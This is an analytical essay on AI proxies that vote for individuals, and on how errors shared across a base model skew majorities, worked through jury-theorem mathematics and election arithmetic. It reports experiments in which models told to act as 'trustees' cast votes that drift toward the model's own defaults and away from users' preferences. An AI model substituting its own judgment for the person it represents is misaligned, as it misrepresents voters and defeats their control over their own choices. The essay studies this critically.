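# Correlated Misrepresentation When Many Voters Delegate to Similar AI Models

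## Voting through AI proxies and how they can misread people

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes, ranks options or states opinions on behalf of one person. Each proxy runs on a base model, a trained language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and a single base model can serve millions of proxies at once. The user or developer personalizes a proxy by adding material such as a questionnaire, a record of past votes or a conversation about politics. Everything else about the proxy comes from the base model, so all proxies on that model share it.

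A proxy misrepresents its user when its vote or stated opinion differs from what the user would have chosen after considering the question. Human representatives often do this too, but the particular worry with AI proxies is that their errors may be correlated. If a base model leans one way on rent control, for example, its proxies may misread many users in the same direction. This is correlated misrepresentation, and adding more voters does not cancel it out. Nobody has yet observed it in a binding mass election. The evidence comes from theory, experiments on models, and smaller settings where people have tried something similar.

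### Who wants AI proxies, and why

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea of AI proxies to César Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning, who proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. Hidalgo wanted to give each citizen a digital twin, a model that uses data about that person to answer as they would. The twin could supply information for a decision or make the decision itself.

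Hidalgo's case starts from low participation. His TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, put median turnout over thirty years at 67% in presidential elections worldwide and 42% in elections to the European Parliament. Letting people vote directly online has not fixed this. *Augmented Democracy* points to Decide Madrid, which gave residents a say over about €30 million of city spending, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, the Senador Virtual site had invited the public to vote on Senate bills for over a decade and got a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concluded that people lack time and attention, and that adding another communication channel does not give them more of either.

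Long ballots are one reason voters might want AI proxies. California's ballot in November 2024 carried ten statewide propositions, followed by judges, school boards and water districts, and the official guide was 128 pages long. The Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, says most voters he knows research the top of the ticket and then guess or leave blanks near the bottom. AI may add to the demand for proxies by making ballots longer. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI makes citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting of laws and the mobilizing of supporters.

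In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy* published by AI Frontiers, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of items, questions with more than two answers, and even a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. They think equal access to proxies could help poorer and less motivated citizens, who vote less often now. They also list ways proxies could go wrong, such as being biased towards the views of the corporation that built them.

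### From advice to a vote the user never sees

Voters can delegate to AI to different degrees. A person might ask a chatbot about a measure and then vote unaided, or have a proxy fill in the ballot and confirm each choice. With full delegation, the proxy votes and the user may never learn that there was a question to vote on. Schneier and Sanders describe a mixture in which the proxy need not consult the user when past behavior clearly indicates their position, but asks when it lacks confidence. This approach depends on the proxy's confidence being well founded, because a proxy that is confident but wrong will not ask.

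A proxy with a given error rate does more harm when it votes without asking the user to confirm, because the user can't catch its mistakes first. Confirmation helps only if people read what they confirm, and someone who turned to a proxy because the ballot had a hundred items probably won't read all hundred.

Many people already ask AI for advice on voting. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) describes US election officials urging caution as voters ask chatbots about polling dates and candidates, and Hall and two colleagues estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT for political advice. Some private organizations have begun delegating actual votes to AI. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human advisers on shareholder votes with an AI system called Proxy IQ, and the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for online organizations whose members vote on proposals.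 Public elections do not accept votes from AI proxies. Schneier and Sanders call the prospect speculative, and Hidalgo asked only for unofficial, non-binding trials.

### Four places where a view gets lost

An AI proxy can misread users who leave things out. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave ABC News the example of a voter who asks a chatbot about Harrison County without naming the state, when seven other states also have a Harrison County. That omission is easy to repair, but it is harder to correct for an exception to their own principles that users never thought to mention. The proxy's questions can also influence what users say. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. Their paper, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describes a parent asked about banning social media for under-15s. The agent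 nudges the parent towards a ban if it opens with children's mental health online, and against one if it opens with whether the state should control what teenagers do online. Users may also distort their views on purpose. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models members of a group who choose strategically which preferences to reveal to their AI representative.

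An AI proxy may have only a thin record of the voter it represents. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Free Systems, describes a Stanford class in which thirty students each talked to an agent about voting. The software saved each student's answers in a preferences file and pasted that file into the model's instructions, with no retraining, so the file was the model's only information about that student. After about twenty questions, one student noticed that the agent kept returning to topics from her opening paragraph. She demanded ten hard questions on other topics, and the agent then asked about gun control and healthcare. Her agent later matched her own earlier votes on all ten test proposals, while the class average was 62%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Another student attached rules and exceptions to his answers. He wanted his reasoning on emissions to cover deforestation too,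 but not corporate "ESG" proposals. A file that recorded only "supports emission limits" would have omitted both the rule and the exception.

**How the model reads the question.** Hall also built an adviser for shareholder votes that followed the principles of a large advisory firm. It agreed with the firm on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but the rate changed noticeably when he altered a few words of the instructions, such as replacing "long-term shareholder value" with "stakeholder accountability". The adviser opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programs, then supported it after he added a passage to the proposal saying that major asset managers backed such ideas. These are one researcher's informal tests, and one changed vote is not enough to estimate an error rate. Still, all voters get the same ballot wording, so a phrase that misleads a base model can mislead it for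 many users at once.

A ballot requires a yes or no even when the model's file on the user doesn't cover the issue. The model then falls back, at least partly, on its default position, which is the answer it gives when told nothing about the user. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured defaults this way in *From Delegates to Trustees*, by asking four models about policies without describing a voter. On contested policies, the defaults leaned liberal. Low and Duys expect that an agent will end up reflecting the firm that built its base model if its user never returns to correct it.

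A forgotten exception or a badly kept file is mostly one user's bad luck. The default is the same for everybody on the model.

### Delegates, trustees and what counts as a mistake

Whether a proxy has erred depends on whether it is meant to be a delegate, which votes as the user would, or a trustee, which votes for what it judges to be in the user's interest. The distinction comes from the theory of representation. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

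Fulay and colleagues tested what the choice does to AI votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of one hundred imaginary Americans. In the delegate condition a model predicted how each would vote. In the trustee condition it scored how well a yes and a no would serve that person, from 0 to 100, over six successive five-year periods. The researchers added up each side's scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

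and took the side with the higher total. With α near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present; with a small α it hardly counts. (They also ran a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.)

On contested policies, telling a model to act as a trustee and look after people's long-term interests made its votes for a varied electorate match its own default more often. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of the profiles when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Republican and low-income profiles moved most. These figures measure the effect of the instruction, but they don't show how often a model would misrepresent a real person, because the profiles don't belong to real people. The models are also old by now.

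The same pull towards the models' defaults looks better on topics with a settled expert view. Fulay and colleagues included five, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, and the trustee votes on these moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The models' defaults happened to agree with the experts on all five topics, so votes that drifted towards the default also moved towards the expert view.

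Votes about facts differ from votes about preferences. If a committee votes on whether a bridge will carry a given load, its answer can be wrong no matter who is voting. The jury theorem, the classic argument that large majorities judge well, concerns votes of this kind. But a vote on whether a town should spend its money on a bridge or a park can only be judged by what each voter wants. Many ballot questions mix the two. Whether fluoride protects teeth is a factual matter, but whether the town should put it in everyone's water also depends on preferences. A trustee that votes yes for someone who would have voted no after thinking it over has misrepresented that person, even if every dentist agrees with the trustee.

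It is hard to test whether a proxy votes as its user would after thinking it over. Researchers can check a personal proxy against preferences its user has expressed, as Gudiño-Rosero notes, but a survey answer may be hasty, and there may be no answer for a vote the user never saw. In the Stanford class, participants were unsure what they thought on many issues, and Hall and his co-authors sometimes felt as though Claude was doing the thinking for them. If the interview helps form the user's views, later agreement between user and proxy is weaker evidence that the proxy represents the user accurately.

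### Ten voters and three patterns of error

Suppose ten people vote through proxies on a new swimming pool. Six want it and four don't. In every version of this example, two of the ten proxies misread their user, so accuracy is always 80%.

If six of ten voters support a proposal and the proxies' errors are random, one supporter's proxy might vote no while one opponent's votes yes, leaving the count at 6–4. A group of ten could be less lucky, but luck matters little in a large electorate. If every proxy has the same 20% chance of error whichever side its user is on, 60% support shows up as about 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so the majority shrinks but survives.

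Now suppose the errors fall on one group. Two of the ten voters are farmers who oppose the pool, but the base model predicts farmers' views poorly and votes yes for both. The count is 8–2. The pool would have passed anyway, but the farmers' opposition wasn't counted, and on a closer question those two errors could have changed the result. The number of wrong votes can't exceed the size of the group, which here is two.

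In the final case, the model's default is against the pool and influences all ten proxies. The four opponents' proxies still vote against it. Two of the six supporters told their proxies very little, so those proxies follow the default and vote against it too. The pool fails 4–6. With ten million voters in the same proportions, it would fail by the same percentage margin. If none of the supporters had told their proxies anything relevant, the vote could have been unanimous against a pool that most people wanted.

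Net directional error is the share of users wrongly moved towards an option minus the share wrongly moved away from it. It is zero in the random version, 20 percentage points towards "no" in the last version, and 20 points towards "yes" in the farmers' version. The tally alone therefore doesn't show whether an error is confined to one group or shared across users. Accuracy doesn't distinguish any of the three versions, so the Stanford agents' 62% is compatible with all of them.

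### How few models there are

The more voters delegate to the same model, the more voters its errors can affect. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) attributes nearly 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026 to just three of them, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates of user share at the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT over 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September. The user and session figures differ because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a full user but adds only one session.

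None of these figures is a count of people who vote through AI, and a developer's share only roughly indicates a base model's share. Model use may be less uniform than developer shares suggest if one company runs several models, or more uniform if several proxy services use the same model. The Stanford students trained their agents in very different ways, one through debate and another by having Claude read her favorite newsletters, but all of the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

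As a safeguard against this, Hidalgo's design would let users pick their prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and switch whenever they liked. Hidalgo also described the opposite extreme, in which every twin runs one algorithm that copies the vote of the local member of Congress. Augmented democracy would then reproduce the present system exactly, and the district would at least have elected the person whose vote the twins copied.

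## Theory: what shared errors do to a majority's accuracy

Real proxies would have less in common than twins that all copy one member of Congress. When voters share only some of their errors, the majority's loss of accuracy is easiest to calculate for votes about facts, which have a correct answer. Votes about preferences need a different calculation.

### Condorcet's theorem and the step that needs independence

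The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, larger groups are right more often (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

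The effect is strong even when each voter is right only 51% of the time. In that case, Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, puts the accuracy of a majority vote at 62% with 250 voters and 98% with 10,000.

If Ann, Bob and Carl are each right two times out of three and their errors are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied. The chance that Ann and Bob are right while Carl is wrong is then 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. Exactly two of them can be right in three ways, which gives 12/27, and the chance that all three are right is 8/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or 74%, against 67% for each person alone.

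We can multiply the three probabilities only if the voters are independent. If Bob and Carl copy Ann, all three are right with probability 2/3 instead of 8/27, and the majority is right as often as Ann is. For very large groups, the proof relies on the law of large numbers, under which the share of correct votes settles near p, and so above one half. When everybody copies Ann, the share is always either zero or 100%, so it never settles near p.

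A secret ballot does not make voters independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that it does. Jurors who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same lying witness or dulled by the same hot courtroom. Similarly, two AI proxies built on the same base model can make the same mistake without communicating.

### How many voters a correlated crowd is worth

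Suppose each voter's error is a number X with variance σ² (1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one, say), and the correlation between any two voters' errors is r. The variance of the average error then has n terms for the individual voters and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent voters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

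m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the effective number of voters. It equals n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. For values of r in between, it approaches 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.1, ten voters count as about five, a hundred as 9.2, and a million as just under ten.

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice from a few ballots. If every voter is wrong 20% of the time, this correlation means that when one voter is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong rises from 20% to 28%.

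The effective number depends on the average correlation over all pairs of voters, so it matters how many voters an influence reaches. Suppose each of a million voters has errors that correlate strongly with those of a hundred friends (r = 0.5) and not at all with anyone else's. The effective number is then about 19,600. If all million voters instead use one base model that produces a much weaker correlation (r = 0.1) between every pair of them, the effective number is only ten. Dividing them equally among three models would raise it to about thirty, provided that the three models' errors were uncorrelated with one another.

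The effective number describes how much the average error varies from one question to the next. It does not by itself give the probability that the majority is wrong, which also depends on how the errors bunch together.

### The error limit of an infinite majority

To calculate that probability, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a one-factor model that is also standard in the study of credit risk. Each voter i has a hidden score

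Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

All voters share W, while each voter i has a separate εᵢ. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A voter is right if their score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. A high W represents a question that misleads everybody. The correlation between two voters' scores is ρ.

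In an infinite crowd, half the voters have an ε below zero and half above, so the individual parts no longer affect which side wins. The majority is right whenever √ρ · W is below Φ⁻¹(p). It is therefore wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

If each voter is right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. At ρ = 0.2, the majority errs when W exceeds 0.84/√0.2 = 1.88, which happens 3% of the time. At ρ = 0.6, W only has to exceed 1.09, and the majority errs 14% of the time. A single voter errs 20% of the time, so at ρ = 0.6 an infinite number of voters removes less than a third of a single voter's error rate. The correlations that Li and Hai measured between different language models would leave 21% to 90% of that error rate.

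Changing the voting rule doesn't remove this limit. A supermajority requirement blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones. Li and Hai prove that some error remains under every rule that uses only the votes. They also show that if voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, a 99% vote in favor may be weaker evidence of quality than a 75% vote, because a 99% vote most likely comes from shared errors.

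The latent correlation ρ in this formula differs from the correlation r behind the effective number of voters. ρ describes the hidden scores, and r describes the errors themselves, which take only two values. Writing c for Φ⁻¹(p), the two are related by

r = [Φ₂(c, c; ρ) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

where Φ₂(c, c; ρ) is the probability that two scores with correlation ρ both fall below c. For p = 0.8, ρ = 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.105, and ρ = 0.6 to an r of about 0.37. Confusing the two makes a large difference. Someone who measured r = 0.37 and put it into the error-limit formula in place of ρ would predict 8% error for the infinite majority, when the model implies 14%.

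### Equal correlations, unequal damage

In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong modeled shared error differently, using an opinion leader who doesn't vote. Each voter copies the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. In the simplest version, the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two voters' errors is then r = π², because the leader links their errors only when both copy.

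When the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability (1 − π)p. If that is more than one half, the majority in a large electorate is still almost always right. If it is less, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the threshold is π = 0.375, where r is about 0.14. As π rises past that point, the majority's error rate in an infinite electorate jumps from zero to 20%, the same as a single voter's.

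The two models can therefore give quite different results for the same r:

| Correlation r between errors | Effective number of voters, very large electorate | Majority's error, one-factor model | Majority's error, opinion-leader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0% | 0% |
| 0.105 | 9.5 | 3% | 0% |
| 0.37 | 2.7 | 14% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

(All rows assume voters who are right 80% of the time.)

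The difference arises because the opinion leader's influence is equally strong on every question, so it is either enough to carry a majority or it isn't. In the one-factor model, the shared influence varies from question to question, and even if it is usually weak, it is occasionally strong enough to carry a majority. AI proxies are probably closer to the one-factor model, since a base model may have a strong default on one ballot measure and hardly any on the next. If so, a low average correlation is less reassuring than the opinion-leader model suggests.

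Karge also gives a condition that covers more than two options and a leader of any accuracy, even one who is always wrong. Let Δp be the margin by which voters, left to themselves, favor the correct option over any rival. Large groups remain reliable as long as π is below Δp/(1 + Δp). For the voters who are right 51% of the time, the margin is two percentage points, so the limit on π is just under 2%. Ten thousand of them looked almost infallible when they voted independently, but they can lose that reliability if each copies the leader one time in fifty.

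Krishna Ladha's theorem of 1992 doesn't need a leader. It allows correlations between any pairs of voters and limits their average. For a large group of equally accurate voters, a standard probability inequality (Cantelli's) shows how low a limit is sufficient. The majority beats a single voter, whatever the source of the correlation, if the average r is below

[(p − ½) / p]²

For p = 0.8 the limit is 0.14, exactly where the opinion-leader majority collapses, so no higher limit would work for every kind of dependence. For p = 0.6 the limit is only 0.03.

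For a million voters, being more accurate than a single voter is a modest achievement. For the majority's error to vanish, Marcus Pivato's 2017 theorem requires the average correlation between voters to shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. An electorate in which people are connected only to a circle of a hundred friends meets this condition, because each new voter has no connection to almost everyone else. Among users of a single base model, the average correlation stays the same as their number grows, because each new user is as correlated with the existing users as they are with one another.

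### When everyone has the same evidence

Franz Dietrich and Christian List modeled jurors who all see the same evidence. Even a perfect reading of that evidence can lead to the wrong verdict, and adding jurors doesn't add evidence, so the majority can't be expected to be right more often than a perfect reading would be.

Theorists have tried to defend Condorcet's theorem by treating the common causes as given. Once the evidence, the witnesses and the room temperature are fixed, the remaining differences between jurors may well be independent. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more than half the time under those particular circumstances, and they won't be if a witness lies convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, since specifying the circumstances in more detail makes independence more plausible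 and competence less so.

A weaker assumption is that voters face helpful circumstances more often than misleading ones. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right then approaches the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they push neither way. Suppose circumstances are helpful in 90% of cases, and each voter is then right 80% of the time. In the other 10% they are misleading, and each voter is right only 20% of the time. A single voter is right in 74% of all cases. Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy toward 90%, but never above it.

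Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. With AI proxies too, shared errors reduce the benefit of adding voters without necessarily making a large vote worse than a small one. Proxies built on the same base model share its knowledge and its interpretation of the ballot text, which limit the accuracy of their majority just as shared evidence limits a jury's.

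### When delegation makes everyone wiser and the group worse

Liquid democracy is an older form of vote delegation in which each voter either votes or passes their vote to another person, who can pass it on together with their own. The German Pirate Party adopted a platform for this in 2010, and a linguistics professor collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* reported his "vote was like a decree".

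Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia studied whether such delegation helps a group find the correct answer. Their assumptions favored delegation, since voters delegated only to people more accurate than themselves and the votes finally cast were independent. They proved that if voters choose only among people they know, any delegation rule that sometimes beats direct voting also does noticeably worse in some large electorates.

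Suppose a thousand voters are each right 60% of the time, and all know an expert who is right 80% of the time. If they vote directly, the majority is almost always right. If they all delegate to the expert, the group's accuracy falls to 80%, even though each voter has made a sensible choice. Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha found cases in which delegation rules do much worse than either direct voting or rule by a single person.

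Procaccia also co-wrote a rebuttal, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). Its model lets voters delegate to anyone in the population, on the grounds that people hear of experts they have never met. The proof that delegation does no harm has two main conditions. The largest block of votes held by one person must grow more slowly than the electorate, and delegation must raise average accuracy by an amount that doesn't fade as the electorate grows. Several plausible patterns of delegation meet both conditions. For example, if less competent people delegate more often but pick their delegates at random, the largest block grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters.

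Other replies change the system. Kahng and his co-authors themselves found that strictly capping the votes one person can hold solves the problem. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes that voters name several acceptable delegates, so that the system can spread votes among them. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) keeps delegations secret until the count, which stops people from choosing delegates because they already look popular, and lets voters rank backup delegates. In simulations based on real voting data, when popular delegates dropped out, these changes cut the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%.

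The rebuttal by Halpern and colleagues doesn't carry over to AI proxies. A base model that serves 40% of voters in a town of a thousand may well serve 40% in a country of a million, so its block would grow in proportion to the electorate. Failing to meet the rebuttal's conditions doesn't prove harm, because they are sufficient but may not be necessary. Unlike the linguistics professor, a base model can also cast different votes for different users. The comparison with the professor fits best when proxies know little about their users and fall back on the default. Li and Pournaras point out that one bias then reaches every vote that goes through the model. Secret delegation would do little to prevent this if people chose the same model because it was cheap or came with their phone.

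### People follow common sources too

One objection is that human voters were never independent. They read the same newspapers and listen to the same party leaders, and John Rawls dismissed simple uses of the jury theorem for this reason in 1971. If majorities can work despite these shared influences, a shared base model may not be much of a change.

The philosopher Estlund gave the most careful defense of voters who follow leaders. The jury theorem requires independence in whether voters are right, not in how they vote. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters, A and B, are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. He assigns probabilities to all eight combinations of right and wrong so that A and B are both right 36% of the time. Independence requires exactly this (0.6 × 0.6), even though both voters follow the leader more than chance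 would explain. Without this deference, their accuracy would have been 55%. Following a good leader can therefore make voters more accurate while the jury theorem still applies.

The example is hard to extend to an electorate, however. When Estlund's leader is wrong, A and B are always right together or wrong together. This is offset when the leader is right, because A and B are then both right less often than chance would predict (32.5% instead of 39%). A million voters can't offset their shared errors this way, because on a yes-or-no question most pairs can't consistently disagree. In a large electorate, errors can only be uncorrelated on average if voters are right about as often when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, which would require them to be very good at noticing the leader's mistakes.

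Estlund thought that followers must add some judgment of their own. He imagines someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten. If the reader's choice of which seven is no better than random, and the paper is right 70% of the time, the reader is right only 58% of the time. By Estlund's rule, the reader would have to be right at least 70% of the time for independence to hold. A reader who knows where the paper tends to be wrong might manage that, as might someone who checks a proxy's ballot and knows the model's usual errors.

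*Are good leaders truly good* describes a paradox in which a reliable leader does more damage than an unreliable one, because voters have good reason to listen to the reliable one and their beliefs become correlated. Suppose that voters who are each right 80% of the time all switch to a model that is right 90% of the time. Each voter becomes more accurate, but if their errors were independent before, the majority in a large electorate goes from almost never being wrong to being wrong 10% of the time. If the voters were instead all following one newspaper that was right 80% of the time, the switch makes the majority more accurate too. Whether AI proxies make majorities less accurate therefore depends on how correlated people's errors were before.

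*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Zurich that shows how easily people lose independence. The researchers put 144 students into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others' estimates. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

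When students saw the others' estimates, their own became much less diverse, but the groups' collective error, measured on a logarithmic scale because a few guesses were enormous, did not fall significantly. A group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates. The individual students must therefore have come closer to the truth on average, while the group gained almost nothing. The students also became more confident, and the true answer tended to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it, so their agreement would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy.

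Before the students saw anyone else's estimate, their typical answer (the geometric mean) was already too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. Keeping people apart doesn't remove this kind of shared error, because they have it before they interact.

Later researchers have disputed how generally social influence does harm. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the Zurich result surprising, since earlier work had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments makes estimates more accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with a combined 2,885 participants. They found that influence can help or hurt a crowd, depending on how centralized the network is and how people's first guesses are distributed.

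## Theory: how a small shared bias changes an election result

For votes about preferences, the test is whether the recorded result matches what the voters wanted. This is easier to calculate than a majority's accuracy on a factual question, because the calculation requires only the number of votes that the proxies move in each direction.

### From what voters want to what the count shows

Let s be the share of voters who want option A, while the rest want B. A fraction d of each side delegates to AI proxies, and everyone else votes in person without mistakes. The proxies record a share a of A's supporters as B voters, and a share b of B's supporters as A voters. Among the delegated votes, A keeps s(1 − a) and gains (1 − s)b. Adding the votes cast in person gives A's recorded share:

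R = (1 − d)s + d[s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b] = s − d[sa − (1 − s)b]

The term in the last pair of square brackets is the net error towards B among delegated votes. Its effect on the result is proportional to d, so if half the voters delegate, the result moves half as much as it would if they all did.

Suppose one million people vote between A and B, and 52% of them want A. Their AI proxies misrecord the votes of 10% of A's supporters and 4% of B's. If everyone delegates, A loses 52,000 votes and gains 19,200. About 93% of the votes are still correct, but A's share falls to 48.7% and B wins. Full delegation lowers A's share by 3.28 percentage points, and A started two points above half. B therefore wins once more than 2/3.28, or about 61%, of the voters delegate.

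| A supporters misrecorded | B supporters misrecorded | Votes A loses | Votes A gains | Correct votes | A's recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 52,000 | 19,200 | 92.9% | 48.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 52,000 | 48,000 | 90.0% | 51.6% |
| 4% | 10% | 20,800 | 48,000 | 93.1% | 54.7% |

(All rows assume that everyone delegates.)

The proxies in the middle row make the most mistakes, but A still wins, by a smaller margin. When both sides face the same error rate a, A's lead over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2a, which here reduces it from 2 points to 1.6. A can fall behind only if the proxies are wrong more than half the time.

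Statisticians face this problem when they use automatic classifiers to count things. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that correctly identifies 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them.

If 10% of roofs have panels, the classifier will report 12.5%, because false alarms on the many bare roofs outnumber misses on the few roofs with panels. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) shows that such a total can stay biased no matter how many cases there are or how accurate the classifier is. For the total to be unbiased, the votes wrongly added to A must equal the votes wrongly taken from it. A poor classifier can meet that condition. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives a toy example of a classifier that is right 77% of the time but gets the total exactly right.

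### Luck fades and bias stays

In a real election, the proxies wouldn't misrecord exactly 10% and 4%. If each proxy errs independently at those rates, the standard deviation of A's total among N delegated votes is

√(N[sa(1 − a) + (1 − s)b(1 − b)])

For a million voters this comes to 255 votes, or less than 0.03 percentage points. For a town of a thousand it is 0.8 points. The net directional error is 3.28 points in both places. In the town, A would still win by chance about one time in twenty. In the larger election, A would win only if random error moved the result fifty standard deviations in A's favor.

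Polls are subject to the same two kinds of error. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* that the margin of error reported with a poll usually covers only random sampling error and leaves out mistakes such as a wrong guess about who will turn out.

Asking a proxy the same question several times also reduces only random error. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models short profiles of real respondents to a US election survey and had the models predict each person's presidential vote. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about each profile five times, and it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of respondents. Taking the majority of the five answers therefore corrected almost none of its errors.

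Errors much smaller than 3.28 points can decide an election. In 2000, officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, printed the presidential candidates in two columns with one column of punch holes between them. Al Gore was second in the left column, but the second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan, who was first in the right column. Someone who read only the left column would still have voted correctly for George W. Bush, but not for Gore. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts et al., 2001) estimates that the layout made at least 2,000 Democratic voters choose Buchanan by mistake, more than Bush's certified margin of 537 votes in Florida. Buchanan's share of the county's absentee ballots, which had a different layout, was only a quarter of his share of election-day ballots.

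Those 2,000 votes equaled about three for every ten thousand cast for Bush or Gore in the state. Because they went to a third candidate, each one moved the margin between Gore and Bush by one vote in Bush's favor. A proxy that turns a vote for A into a vote for B changes the margin by two.

Switzerland's vote on electronic identity cards in September 2025 was also close, with 50.39% in favor according to the e-ID team's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025). If proxies had misrecorded the votes of 10% of the Yes voters and 4% of the No voters who delegated, delegation by about 13% of the electorate would have been enough for No to win.

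### Who delegates, and to which model

The 61% threshold assumes that both sides delegate equally often. If half of A's supporters delegate but only a fifth of B's do, B wins with just 36% of all voters delegating, and A gets 49.8%. If a fifth of A's supporters and half of B's delegate, A gets 51.9% and the bias hardly matters. A survey that measures only how many people use proxies would therefore not be enough to predict the damage.

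The effect of biased proxies also depends on what delegators would have done without them. Hidalgo's case for digital twins was that many people don't vote. Suppose half of the million stay at home, and that 55% of them want A, compared with 49% of those who vote. Without proxies A loses, although 52% of the whole million want it. If proxies with the 10% and 4% error rates vote for everyone at home, A wins with just over 50.1%, so the biased proxies represent the public better than low turnout does. But if 51% of each group wanted A, the same proxies would make A lose a vote it would have won without them.

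With several base models, the overall error is the average of the models' net directional errors, weighted by how many delegators use each one, provided that each model's users are a cross-section of the voters. Suppose one model has the 3.28-point error towards B, another leans one point towards A, and a third is neutral. With equal numbers of users, the average error is 0.76 points and A wins. If 70% use the first model, 20% the second and 10% the third, the average is 2.1 points and B wins. Competition between models reduces the error less if they all lean the same way, because no mixture can then be less biased than its least biased model.

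### Ballots with more than two options

In a contest between several parties, a table replaces the two error rates. It gives the share of each party's supporters that the proxies record for every other party. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) uses such a table, called a misclassification matrix, and warns that even good classifiers give biased estimates of each group's share, particularly for small groups.

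With three candidates, a model can change the winner even if it records every supporter of the top two correctly. Suppose A has 36% support, B has 34% and C has 30%, and the proxies record a tenth of C's supporters as B voters. B then wins by 37% to 36%, although 97% of the votes are correct. More voters would make this outcome more certain. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong result goes to zero if the right option is expected to lead every rival, and to one if any rival is expected to lead it.

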